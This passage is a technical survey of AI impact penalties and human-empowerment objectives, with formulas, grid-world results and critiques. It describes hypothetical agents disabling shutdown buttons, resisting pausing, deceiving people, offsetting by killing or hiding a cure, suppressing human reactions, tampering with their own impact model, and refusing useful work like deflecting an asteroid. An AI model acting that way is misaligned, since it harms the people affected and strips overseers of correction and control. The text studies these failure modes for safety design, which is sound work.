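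Penalising an agent's empowerment can also reward destruction. While a vase is intact, the agent can choose whether to break it. Breaking it removes that choice and permanently lowers the agent's empowerment.

### Counting the goals people can reach

The remaining possibility is to maximise people's options. Earlier assistants did this for one person at a time, using approximations of empowerment. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham designed an objective for whole populations. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of its formulas from axioms. They object that empowerment, as a channel capacity, does not account for goals and assumes that people never make mistakes.

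Their robot has a list of possible goals for each person and a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. A goal is a set of states that the person might like the world to be in. The robot does not try to work out what anyone actually wants.

The robot first calculates each person's capability to attain each goal. For person $h$ and goal $g$ in state $s$,

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and does not}\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_h^{g}(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

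where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, reduced for delay.

It then adds up these capabilities to get the person's individual power in bits:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, has a 50% chance of achieving whichever of the four outcomes they aim for. Squaring each chance gives one quarter, and the four quarters add up to 1, which gives 0 bits.

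The third formula combines everyone's power at one moment:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the robot's objective penalises inequality. With $\xi = 1$, if one person has 3 bits and another has 1 bit, the sum is $2^{-3} + 2^{-1} = 0.625$ and the aggregate is about 0.68. If they have 2 bits each, the sum is 0.5 and the aggregate is 1.

| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Aggregate $P$ |
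|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show how the formula protects a person's last binary choice. When two people have 1 bit each, no amount of power given to one can make up for taking the other's bit, because the aggregate only approaches zero from below.

That protection weakens as the number of other people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that it holds against gains for up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ others who start with 1 bit each. When $\xi = 1$, that is one person. If three people then have 1 bit each, raising two of them above 2 bits outweighs taking away the third person's only choice. Protecting someone against gains for eight billion others who start with 1 bit each would require a $\xi$ of about 33.

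Next, the robot extends the aggregate over time and uncertainty. For each possible future, it adds up a penalty that grows at any step where $P$ is low:

$$B_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_r^{k}\; 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

It then averages over the possible futures to get the long-term score:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[B_t^{\rho}\big]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount factor, $\eta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises unequal power over time, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it penalises uncertainty. With two time steps, no uncertainty or discounting, and $\eta = \rho = 1$, an aggregate of 1 at both steps gives $L = 0$, while 0 followed by 2 gives about −0.32, so the robot prefers the steady course.

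Finally, the robot chooses actions by "soft" maximisation:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\;\propto\; 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ is the long-term score, in bits, that action $a$ leads to. With $\beta_r = 5$, the robot is 32 times as likely to take one action as another that scores 1 bit lower. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice those aspects.

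### Confirmation, menus and off switches

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The grid had only one person and no off switch, so the experiment didn't test the aggregate across people or the robot's response to shutdown.

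The other predictions come from mathematical examples. The robot should ask for confirmation before it obeys, because people give wrong orders by accident. If they do so 10% of the time and discount each step by 1%, the discounted chance of reaching each goal is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once, 0.96 when it asks once, and slightly less than 0.96 when it asks twice. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. They expect it to follow social norms for similar reasons.

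The robot also limits the number of options it offers, because people with a long menu are more likely to choose wrongly. The best menu size is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks what they want. For $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives 19 options. By the same model, however, someone facing 19 options gets what they wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for a menu of five. The robot still prefers 19, because it counts them as 2.4 bits of power and the five as 1.8. Many people would choose the shorter menu.

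Heitzig and Potham expect self-protection to be one of the sub-goals of a robot that helps people, because destroying the robot would permanently end that help. In their model, the robot disables its "destroy" button under most settings but usually leaves a "pause" button working, because being able to pause the robot is itself a choice worth 1 bit.

The more useful the robot thinks it is, the less pausing it tolerates. Suppose people pause it with probability $p$ at each step and lose $d$ bits of power while it is paused. If the robot is patient and people have plenty of power either way, it keeps the pause button working only when $p \times d$ is below about 1. In a simulation where the robot's help was worth 10 bits, the limit was a pause probability of about 9%. If the robot believed its help was worth 100 bits, the limit would be near 1% under this rule.

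So instrumental convergence returns, because the robot's survival is a means to its final goal of human power. This matters most when the robot is wrong about how useful it is, which is also when people most need the off switch. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down, or even start minimising human power. They propose this to stop people from depending on it too much, but it would presumably also make the robot value a working off switch more.

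Heitzig and Potham list other possible side effects. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if accurate ones would make them coordinate badly. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call such effects undesirable, because the robot causes them only when doing so raises aggregate human power. That defence works only if the formula measures power correctly, and an incorrect formula would be a specification failure.

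### When helping one person traps another

A robot that serves one user can leave other people with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this in 5-by-5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that block the way. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

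| What the assistant can do | Maximising user's empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harm to bystanders was common under both objectives, but the empowerment objective caused much less of it once the assistant became more capable. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. An assistant that maximises empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it already allows for the movement.

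The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. That counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. The bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing, so the percentages partly measure a failure to help.

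Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. A plain sum also treats 3 bits for one person and 1 bit for the other as equal to 2 bits each, which Heitzig and Potham's aggregate does not. They have not yet tested their aggregate with more than one person.

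### Which goals to count

Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't need information about people's actual goals, but someone still has to give it a list of possible goals. The axioms require only that every state of the world fulfil at least one goal on the list. They don't specify how finely to divide the goals, and the power formula counts every goal equally.

Suppose a list contains 1,024 goals of the form "watch channel $n$" and one goal of leaving the house, and the person can attain all of them with certainty. Locking the front door lowers their power from 10.0014 bits to 10. Adding two television channels then raises it above its original level. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this kind of distortion can occur and that someone could manipulate the list deliberately.

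One remedy in the 2026 paper is to drop the separate list and make every possible state a goal. The front door would then matter more, because so many states lie beyond it. But the count would depend on how the robot's model divides the world into states, as it did with the spinning fan. If the model recorded every pixel on the television but only a few facts about the street, more channels would again score higher. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected a similar choice for complex worlds, partly because refining the model would change the results badly.

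The list also has to cover what people value about how an outcome comes about. Someone may want to win an election honestly or raise their own children, and a description of the final state can't capture this unless it includes the history. If the model of people's behaviour overestimates how well they can use their options, the robot will overestimate their power.

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive generic human goals from what language models have learned, which would avoid collecting data about any individual's wishes. They warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and models of the world. A robot with such a model could score well while the people around it had very little power.

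## Keeping the world as if the AI had never been switched on

Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a list of the goals that people might have. An impact penalty can do without such a list if the designer has something else to measure against. One natural choice is the world as it would have been without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, build an objective on this comparison:

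$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is the utility function for the task, $R$ measures the AI's impact, and $\mu$ is the penalty weight. The penalty is meant to make even a badly chosen $u$ safe. If it works, a powerful AI told to make paperclips would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

For this to work, $u$ needs an upper limit. If every paperclip were worth another point, the agent could outweigh any penalty by making enough of them. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 blog post in which Armstrong first set out the idea, therefore uses a utility that rises with the number of paperclips up to a thousand and then stays flat. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the agent should be able to get close to the maximum without much difficulty.

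The comparison also requires some chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein send the start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. The agent compares its predictions given $X$, the event that the signal gets through, with its predictions given $\neg X$, the event that it doesn't. A blocked signal can be extremely unlikely, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how probable the condition is.

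The AI also sits in a sealed box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running. If they could, their reactions would make the two worlds differ before the AI had done anything.

### Measuring the difference

Relative entropy, seemingly the obvious measure, would make the penalty infinite whether the AI made one paperclip or conquered the planet. It is infinite whenever the first distribution allows something that the second rules out. This is always the case here, because every possible world includes the fact that the signal did or did not get through, so $P_X$ and $P_{\neg X}$ have no world in common.

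Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a bounded measure of divergence, without settling on one. The sum of squared differences, which belongs to the family they mention, reduces to $\sum P_X^2 + \sum P_{\neg X}^2$ when the two futures have no worlds in common. This is large when either future is concentrated on a few worlds, so it would penalise an AI that steers the world to one precise outcome but would hardly penalise one that wrecks the world unpredictably. They also consider comparing the general shapes of the two distributions, such as their variances and peaks, but point out that a world completely rebuilt to serve $u$ might happen to have the right shape.

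Their most concrete proposal describes each world by millions or billions of variables, and treats worlds with the same values as identical. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's own electricity use can't be on the list, because it would reveal whether the signal got through. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

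$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w\mid X) - P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

The variables don't have to matter to anyone. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb many of them, and each new variable makes it harder to find a drastic plan that disturbs none.

Taken literally, though, the formula is too lenient. Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes" if the AI stays off. Each possible list of all 30 values then has a probability of about one in a billion. An AI that forces one variable to "yes" doubles the probability of half the lists, so $R$ is only about one billionth. Forcing 20 of the 30 gives an $R$ of about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein draw the penalty as a box that limits the AI in every direction, which suggests they want a limit on each variable. Comparing the probabilities for each variable separately would provide that limit, and forcing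 a single variable to "yes" would then give an $R$ of 0.5.

The result still depends on which variables are used to measure impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact means the amount of matter displaced, that shift counts as a far larger impact than killing everyone.

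A different measure in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is based on how much it matters to know that the AI ran. They take a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of facts about the world, and define

$$R = \max_{u'\in\mathcal{U},\; S\subset\mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}(u'\mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u'\mid S,\neg X)\big|$$

The facts in $S$ reveal effects of the AI that would otherwise cancel out on average. For example, an AI might make war more likely if one candidate wins an election and less likely by the same amount if the other wins. Its average effect would be zero, but the effect shows up once $S$ includes the winner's name. One proposed way to choose $\mathcal{U}$ is to have a superintelligence pick functions that probably include what people actually value. This requires much of the information about human values that a general impact measure was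 supposed to make unnecessary.

They also consider treating an AI as low-impact if nobody could later detect that it had run. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little effect on the world. To measure this, they imagine an ideal reasoner who receives a growing random sample of all the facts about the world at a later time, say 50 years on. $R$ is the fraction of the facts the reasoner is expected to need before the evidence is more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis, $X$ or $\neg X$, as under the other.

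As written, $R$ has the wrong sign for a penalty. A billionth of the facts might be enough to detect an AI that rebuilt the planet, while detecting a discreet AI might take half of them. Subtracting $\mu R$ would therefore penalise the discreet AI more, so a designer would have to use something like $1 - R$ instead.

### Why seizing resources should stop paying

Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and an agent that does nothing scores 0. Any plan with a weighted penalty above 1 then scores below 0, however well it does the task, so the agent never chooses it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem suggested that a penalty has to outweigh whatever the resources add to the task score. Because $u$ is bounded, resources can never add more than 1 point, no matter how cleverly the agent uses them.

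The enchanted broom would no longer gain by building a second broom. It should also no longer gain by resisting shutdown, at least once the cauldron is full, because switching it off brings the workshop closer to the baseline.

This argument assumes that doing nothing costs almost nothing, and that seizing resources always produces a large $R$. Both assumptions can fail.

### Curing cancer with minimum impact

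Suppose the designers ask for a cure for cancer, with as little other impact as possible. A successful cure lowers the death rate, reduces hospitals' income and changes what doctors talk about. None of this would have happened if the AI had stayed off, so all of it counts towards the penalty $R$. After earning its reward for the cure, the AI can lower $R$ by killing as many people as the cure saves, or by making sure nobody learns of the cure.

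This is offsetting, and it can happen in much simpler tasks. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an example agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a system that builds a house and then keeps the owner out, because living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy.

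*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces the problem to how designers write rewards. Designers usually want a task done for its consequences, but they reward only its completion. The penalty is then the only term that covers those consequences, and it discourages the AI from causing them.

Both groups suggest exempting whatever the completed task causes. But a cure that spreads from person to person might later harm the people it reaches, and the exemption would cover that harm too. Some later baselines remove the incentive for all offsetting, which goes too far because some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it behind it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase inside.

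Offsetting results from a gap in the definition, because $R$ treats a saved patient the same as a side effect. Hiding a cure from the whole world takes a lot of control over people, so this gap also gives the agent a reason to seek power.

### When every action changes the weather

Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they change where storms form. Running a laboratory's ventilation for an afternoon will eventually move almost every molecule of air on Earth from where it would otherwise have been. If $R$ counts these displaced molecules, every action has close to the maximum impact, so the penalty has no effect on which action the agent prefers. This is another gap in the definition, and it brings back every incentive the penalty was meant to remove. For example, the penalty would not deter the agent from deliberately causing a hurricane if that helped the research.

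Armstrong and Levinstein answer that only predictable effects should count. In their example, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice, and that vote decides the election. They think this should count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close.

The agent should estimate the probability of a hurricane in Florida given $X$ and given $\neg X$ before subtracting one from the other. If both probabilities are 10%, the difference is zero, even though the actual hurricanes would strike on different days. If the agent instead estimates how much the two actual worlds will differ, it will always find a large difference.

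One reader of Armstrong's 2012 post defended this approach with a model in which a hurricane happens if an odd number of many small causes occur, so changing any one cause always changes the outcome. But if the agent knows each of the other causes with only 90% confidence, its own action shifts the probability of a hurricane by about 1.2 percentage points when there are 20 other causes, and by about two in ten billion when there are 100.

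Other readers replied with a case where the agent can foresee the effect. Someone asks an AI whether a computer program ever halts. The AI works out that a "yes" would prove a theorem, which would lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would reveal that the question matters. Every response has a large, predictable impact, so the AI looks for a drastic way to cancel it.

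A more capable AI will run into more cases like this, because it can predict more. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about agents with very good models of physics. If the penalty doesn't distinguish between the changes such an agent foresees, the agent will either refuse to act or, if the penalty weight is low enough, cause real harm along with the harmless changes. An agent has to predict side effects to avoid them, so limiting its foresight isn't a good solution. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used the comparison of probabilities in practice.

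### Holding the world still

Another reader of the 2012 post objected that the AI would spread nanotechnology across the planet to cancel its own butterfly effects and keep the world on its original course. The reader argued that a huge penalty on differences between worlds would produce something that will "exert lots and lots of power".

The reply was the argument from bounded utility. The AI can always do nothing, and covering the planet in machines would surely incur a penalty larger than the 1 point that any task can earn. That works if the penalty for doing nothing is small. But suppose people notice that the AI is running, and their reactions will incur a penalty of 50 points even if it does nothing. A worldwide effort to suppress those reactions might reduce the penalty to 5, improving the score by 45 points. The limit on $u$ can't prevent this, because the whole gain comes from a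 smaller penalty.

The AI would also gain by getting the cancer researchers to go on with their old projects, as they would have done if it had stayed off. Taylor and colleagues likewise imagine a penalised system that uses every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it.

This is the clearest case of instrumental convergence among the problems so far. Control helps an agent keep $R$ low, just as it helps one make paperclips, and an agent that has to keep correcting the world also has a reason to stay switched on. The sealed box helps by lowering the penalty for inaction, but only until someone outside finds out that the AI is running.

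### A backup that makes both agents look harmless

Suppose the designers build two AIs to cure cancer, each set to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that if it had stayed off, the other would have done nearly the same things. So each assigns itself an $R$ close to zero, even though together they may transform the world.

The problem can arise even with a single AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the wire blocks the signal, the designers will probably just try again. The world used for comparison then contains the same AI, started a little later. If there is a 99% chance that this replacement would turn every hospital into a laboratory, an AI that does so now raises the probability of that outcome by only one percentage point.

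This is a gap in the definition, because the baseline no longer describes a world without a powerful AI. The gap removes the penalty for seizing power, though it doesn't by itself make power useful. An agent might also create a backup deliberately, and building helpers is also a way around other penalties.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the other AIs exist. They call this a patch for one problem, and warn that repeatedly patching an idea shows only that people have run out of objections.

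Naiff and Goel also worry that the AI calculates $R$ with its own model of the world. If it could change the model, it could make any plan look harmless. They think an AI has a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because once it has corrupted its impact measure, it is free to pursue its real goals in the world.

### Letting the wanted effects through

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that nobody wants an AI with no impact at all, so they look for ways to exempt the intended good effect from the impact penalty. Designers can't list every bad effect in advance, but they usually have a much clearer idea of the good effect they want.

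The simplest is to exempt the AI's message. Let $O$ be the text that the AI sends out, such as the recipe for a drug. If the signal fails, a random text generator sends a message instead, so there is some tiny chance of the same recipe appearing without the AI. The penalty becomes

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w\mid X,O) - P(V_w\mid \neg X,O)\big|$$

Both worlds now contain the recipe. If doctors use it and fewer patients die, deaths fall in both worlds, so the AI gains nothing by undoing that benefit. But if the AI also copied itself onto other computers, only the world with the AI would change, so the penalty would still apply. The drawback is that nothing restrains the content of the message, so a recipe for a poison or a very persuasive letter would also be exempt from the penalty.

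They therefore also try exempting an announcement of success instead of the message. Suppose the AI has to recommend one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its advice if the signal fails. A year later, the owners announce that the advice was good if the recommended stock has beaten all the others. A random choice would lead to this announcement one time in a thousand. The AI has to keep the world close to the one in which a random choice happened to be the best stock, so it can pick the best stock but can't rig the market.

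Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI to a pump that raises the probability of something that could have happened anyway. This also limits what the AI can do. If a cure is one of a thousand compounds already in a laboratory's freezer, someone could have found it by a lucky guess, and a world where that happened is a reasonable basis for comparison. If the cure requires a long series of discoveries, the chance of making them all by luck is practically zero, and a world where that happened would be too strange to use as a comparison.

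One remedy uses two AIs. In the example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if it is aimed correctly. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the planet has a large impact. So the designers ask one AI, Alice, for the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one. Alice's objective covers only the worlds in which Bob stayed off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever Alice does, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Bob's objective works the same way, covering only the worlds in which Alice stayed off. In fact both AIs are almost certain to be on, in which case the laser receives both correct coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

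The scheme in Armstrong's 2015 post *High impact from low impact* doesn't depend on deceiving the AI, though the post drew the objection that an AI would recognize the deception. Alice can be sure that Bob is running and still give the right coordinate, because worlds where Bob is running don't affect Alice's score.

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that harm after the asteroid impact doesn't count, because the asteroid hits the Earth in the worlds that count for Alice. One reader imagined an AI paying for extra computers with a Ponzi scheme, sold only to people who wouldn't ask for their money back before the impact. Armstrong himself worries that an AI could build a helper that behaves well if the other AI is off and wildly if it is on. The method also fails for robots that can move around and see each other, because they would have to act on an assumption they can see is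 false.

In a comment on *link paper on reduced impact ideas*, Vanessa Kosoy questioned how much the scheme adds. If the designers have an exact mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a program that only solves equations could safely calculate where to aim. If the AI has to work out the physics, the "correct" coordinate might be one that affects the world in unintended ways.

### Setting the penalty weight

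Even with a good measure of impact, the designers still have to choose the penalty's weight, $\mu$. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designers might lower it a million times with no result, then skip the safe range on the next step.

In some cases no safe range exists. Suppose a cancer AI has three options. Doing nothing scores 0 on both $u$ and $R$. A modest research programme has a $u$ of 0.5 and an $R$ of 10. Taking over the world's laboratories has a $u$ of 1, and its $R$ depends on the impact measure.

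| $R$ for the takeover | Does nothing | Runs the modest programme | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $\mu$ above 0.05 | $\mu$ from 0.0056 to 0.05 | $\mu$ below 0.0056 |
| 15 | $\mu$ above 0.067 | Never | $\mu$ below 0.067 |

In the second row, the takeover has only one and a half times the impact of the modest programme but does twice as much for the task. Any weight low enough to make the programme worthwhile makes the takeover even more attractive. The first row has a safe range of weights, but Lindner and colleagues point out that lowering the weight in fixed steps can skip such a range. In this example, steps of 0.1 would go straight from 0.1, where the AI does nothing, to 0, where there is no penalty.

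Turner, writing as TurnTrout, works out when a safe range of the penalty weight $\mu$ must exist. Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the best and worst of those plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Then, once $\mu$ is low enough for a reasonable plan to score highest, it can fall to a third of that value before any catastrophe scores highest. A designer who halves the weight at each step can't skip a range that wide. The starting weight also has to be high enough to be safe, and Turner suggests one that allows about as much impact as making a single paperclip.

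Turner's result moves the problem from the weight to the impact measure, which has to rate catastrophes as far more impactful than useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein's measures may not do this for a task like curing cancer. The useful plan has a large $R$ because people would notice the cure. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that even the news that an AI had done something might influence AI research, economic policy and philosophy. But a takeover could have a small $R$ if the AI used its new power to set the measured variables to their expected values. They acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might manage this, and rely on the variables to detect its growing power before it reaches that point.

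Designers who gradually lower the penalty's weight also have to recognise when they have lowered it too far. Naiff and Goel note that the AI may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't, so a setting could look safe to them even if it would lead to damage years later.

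## Penalising the loss of reachable states

Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one in which the AI had stayed off, but they left open which differences should count. One answer is to count only the loss of reachable states. An agent that moves a vase to another shelf has changed the world, but it can move the vase back. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

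Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed a penalty of this kind in 2018. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a post announcing the idea, defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent's objective doesn't require. The full paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first defines how easily an agent in state $x$ can get to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

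Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from one state to the other. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is the probability of ever reaching the state, however many steps it takes.

The penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss over all states:

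$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; R(b;s) - R(c;s)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the agent's current state, $b$ is the baseline state and $K$ is the number of possible states. Each state that is harder to reach from $c$ than from $b$ adds to the penalty, and states that are easier to reach do not change it. The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus $\beta\, d_{RR}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

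Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not mend, and the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter. There are four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, so the penalty is 0.75.

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. They give the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break an egg for an omelette incurs no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. Relative reachability does penalise further damage, but by amounts that shrink quickly. Each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the total penalty for $k$ breakages is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first breakage adds 0.5, the fifth 0.03 and the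 tenth 0.001.

This matters for any task that requires irreversible steps. If an omelette takes three eggs, breaking them incurs a penalty of 0.875, and breaking a vase afterwards adds only 0.0625. A penalty weight can permit the omelette and still protect the vase only if the omelette is worth more than 14 times what the agent gains by breaking the vase. With ten eggs, the omelette has to be worth about 2,000 times that gain.

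### Three worlds to compare with

The baseline can be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing for just this step. Two examples with conveyor belts show how these baselines differ.

The first belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Nobody has eaten the sushi in the starting state, so an agent that uses that state as its baseline is penalised if the person eats it. The agent therefore has a reason to take the sushi away. Krakovna calls this interference and warns, in an interview on the podcast AXRP, that it could lead an agent to take control of its surroundings to keep them stable and stop people from using up options. The other two baselines avoid the problem because they compare the world with one in which the person also eats the sushi.

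The second belt is the one from the earlier example of offsetting, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase and then puts it back on the belt, where it breaks. The agent does this with the "never acted" baseline. With the pausing baseline, the rescued vase becomes the new default as soon as it is off the belt, so the agent leaves it alone.

But the pausing baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so it would break even if the agent paused. The usual remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent lets go and what happens if it pauses, keeping it idle afterwards in both cases. The agent is then penalised for the breakage at the moment it lets go.

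That still fails when the agent could prevent the harm later. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives the example of a self-driving car that, once it has accelerated, will by default run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty and may even add to it.

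| Baseline | Stops other people's changes? | Undoes its own useful work? | Notices delayed harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Not in the vase example | Yes |
| Agent never acted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent paused at this step | No | No | Only partly, even with simulation |

The 2018 paper recommended the pausing baseline, but Krakovna later gave it up because an agent should sometimes undo the effects of its own actions, for example by braking before a red light or closing the front door behind it on the way to the shop. Krakovna now prefers a baseline in which the agent never acted, and would use the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The agent would earn a point for every step at which the vase is whole, so it would earn fewer points if it put the vase back on the belt.

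Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent keeps earning points after it has finished the task, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. A reward large enough to stop it from undoing its work might also make it ignore any harm that comes with the finished state. And some tasks have no finished state to reward. Krakovna also suggests restarting the comparison each time the agent earns a task reward, but calls this ad hoc in the interview. Without a restart, an agent that has worked for years has to compare the world with one that has been without it for years.

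### Results in small grids

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested the combinations with a simple learning agent in three grid worlds. Two were the conveyor belt worlds. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route lets the agent push the box somewhere it can be moved back from. The table shows what went wrong with each combination.

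| Measure | Starting state | Agent never acted | Agent paused at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent get back to the baseline? | Corners the box | Corners the box, and in one version puts the vase back | Corners the box |
| Relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back in most versions | No failures |

Attainable utility, a related measure discussed next, gave much the same pattern as relative reachability. The version of relative reachability that passed the vase test with the "never acted" baseline ignores how far away states are and penalises only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalise it, and the agent has no penalty to reduce by putting the vase back.

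The box test is the only one of the three where the agent did much better with the penalty than without it. On a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the failure, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 with the vase, 0.8 with the sushi and 0 with the box. The vase and sushi tests, which use conveyor belts, are mainly for checking whether a penalty creates new problems.

The choice of penalty weight also helped. For each combination, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a measure of their true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The results therefore show that a good weight exists in these worlds, but not that a designer could find one in an unfamiliar world, where nobody has such a measure.

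*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the work, reports that a separately programmed comparison in the attainable utility paper gave similar results, except for one disagreement in a test with an off switch.

### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) arrived at almost the same penalty from a different starting point. They reasoned that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do a different task in the same environment. For example, breaking a vase is a problem if the next task is to put flowers in it.

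Their agent earns extra reward for how well it could carry out a future task chosen at random, where each task is to reach one particular state. By itself, this brings back the sushi problem, since eaten sushi rules out tasks that involve sushi. They therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set off for the same goal, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. In a world without chance, the credit for goal $i$ is

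$$V_i = \min\big(\gamma^{n_i},\, \gamma^{n'_i}\big)$$

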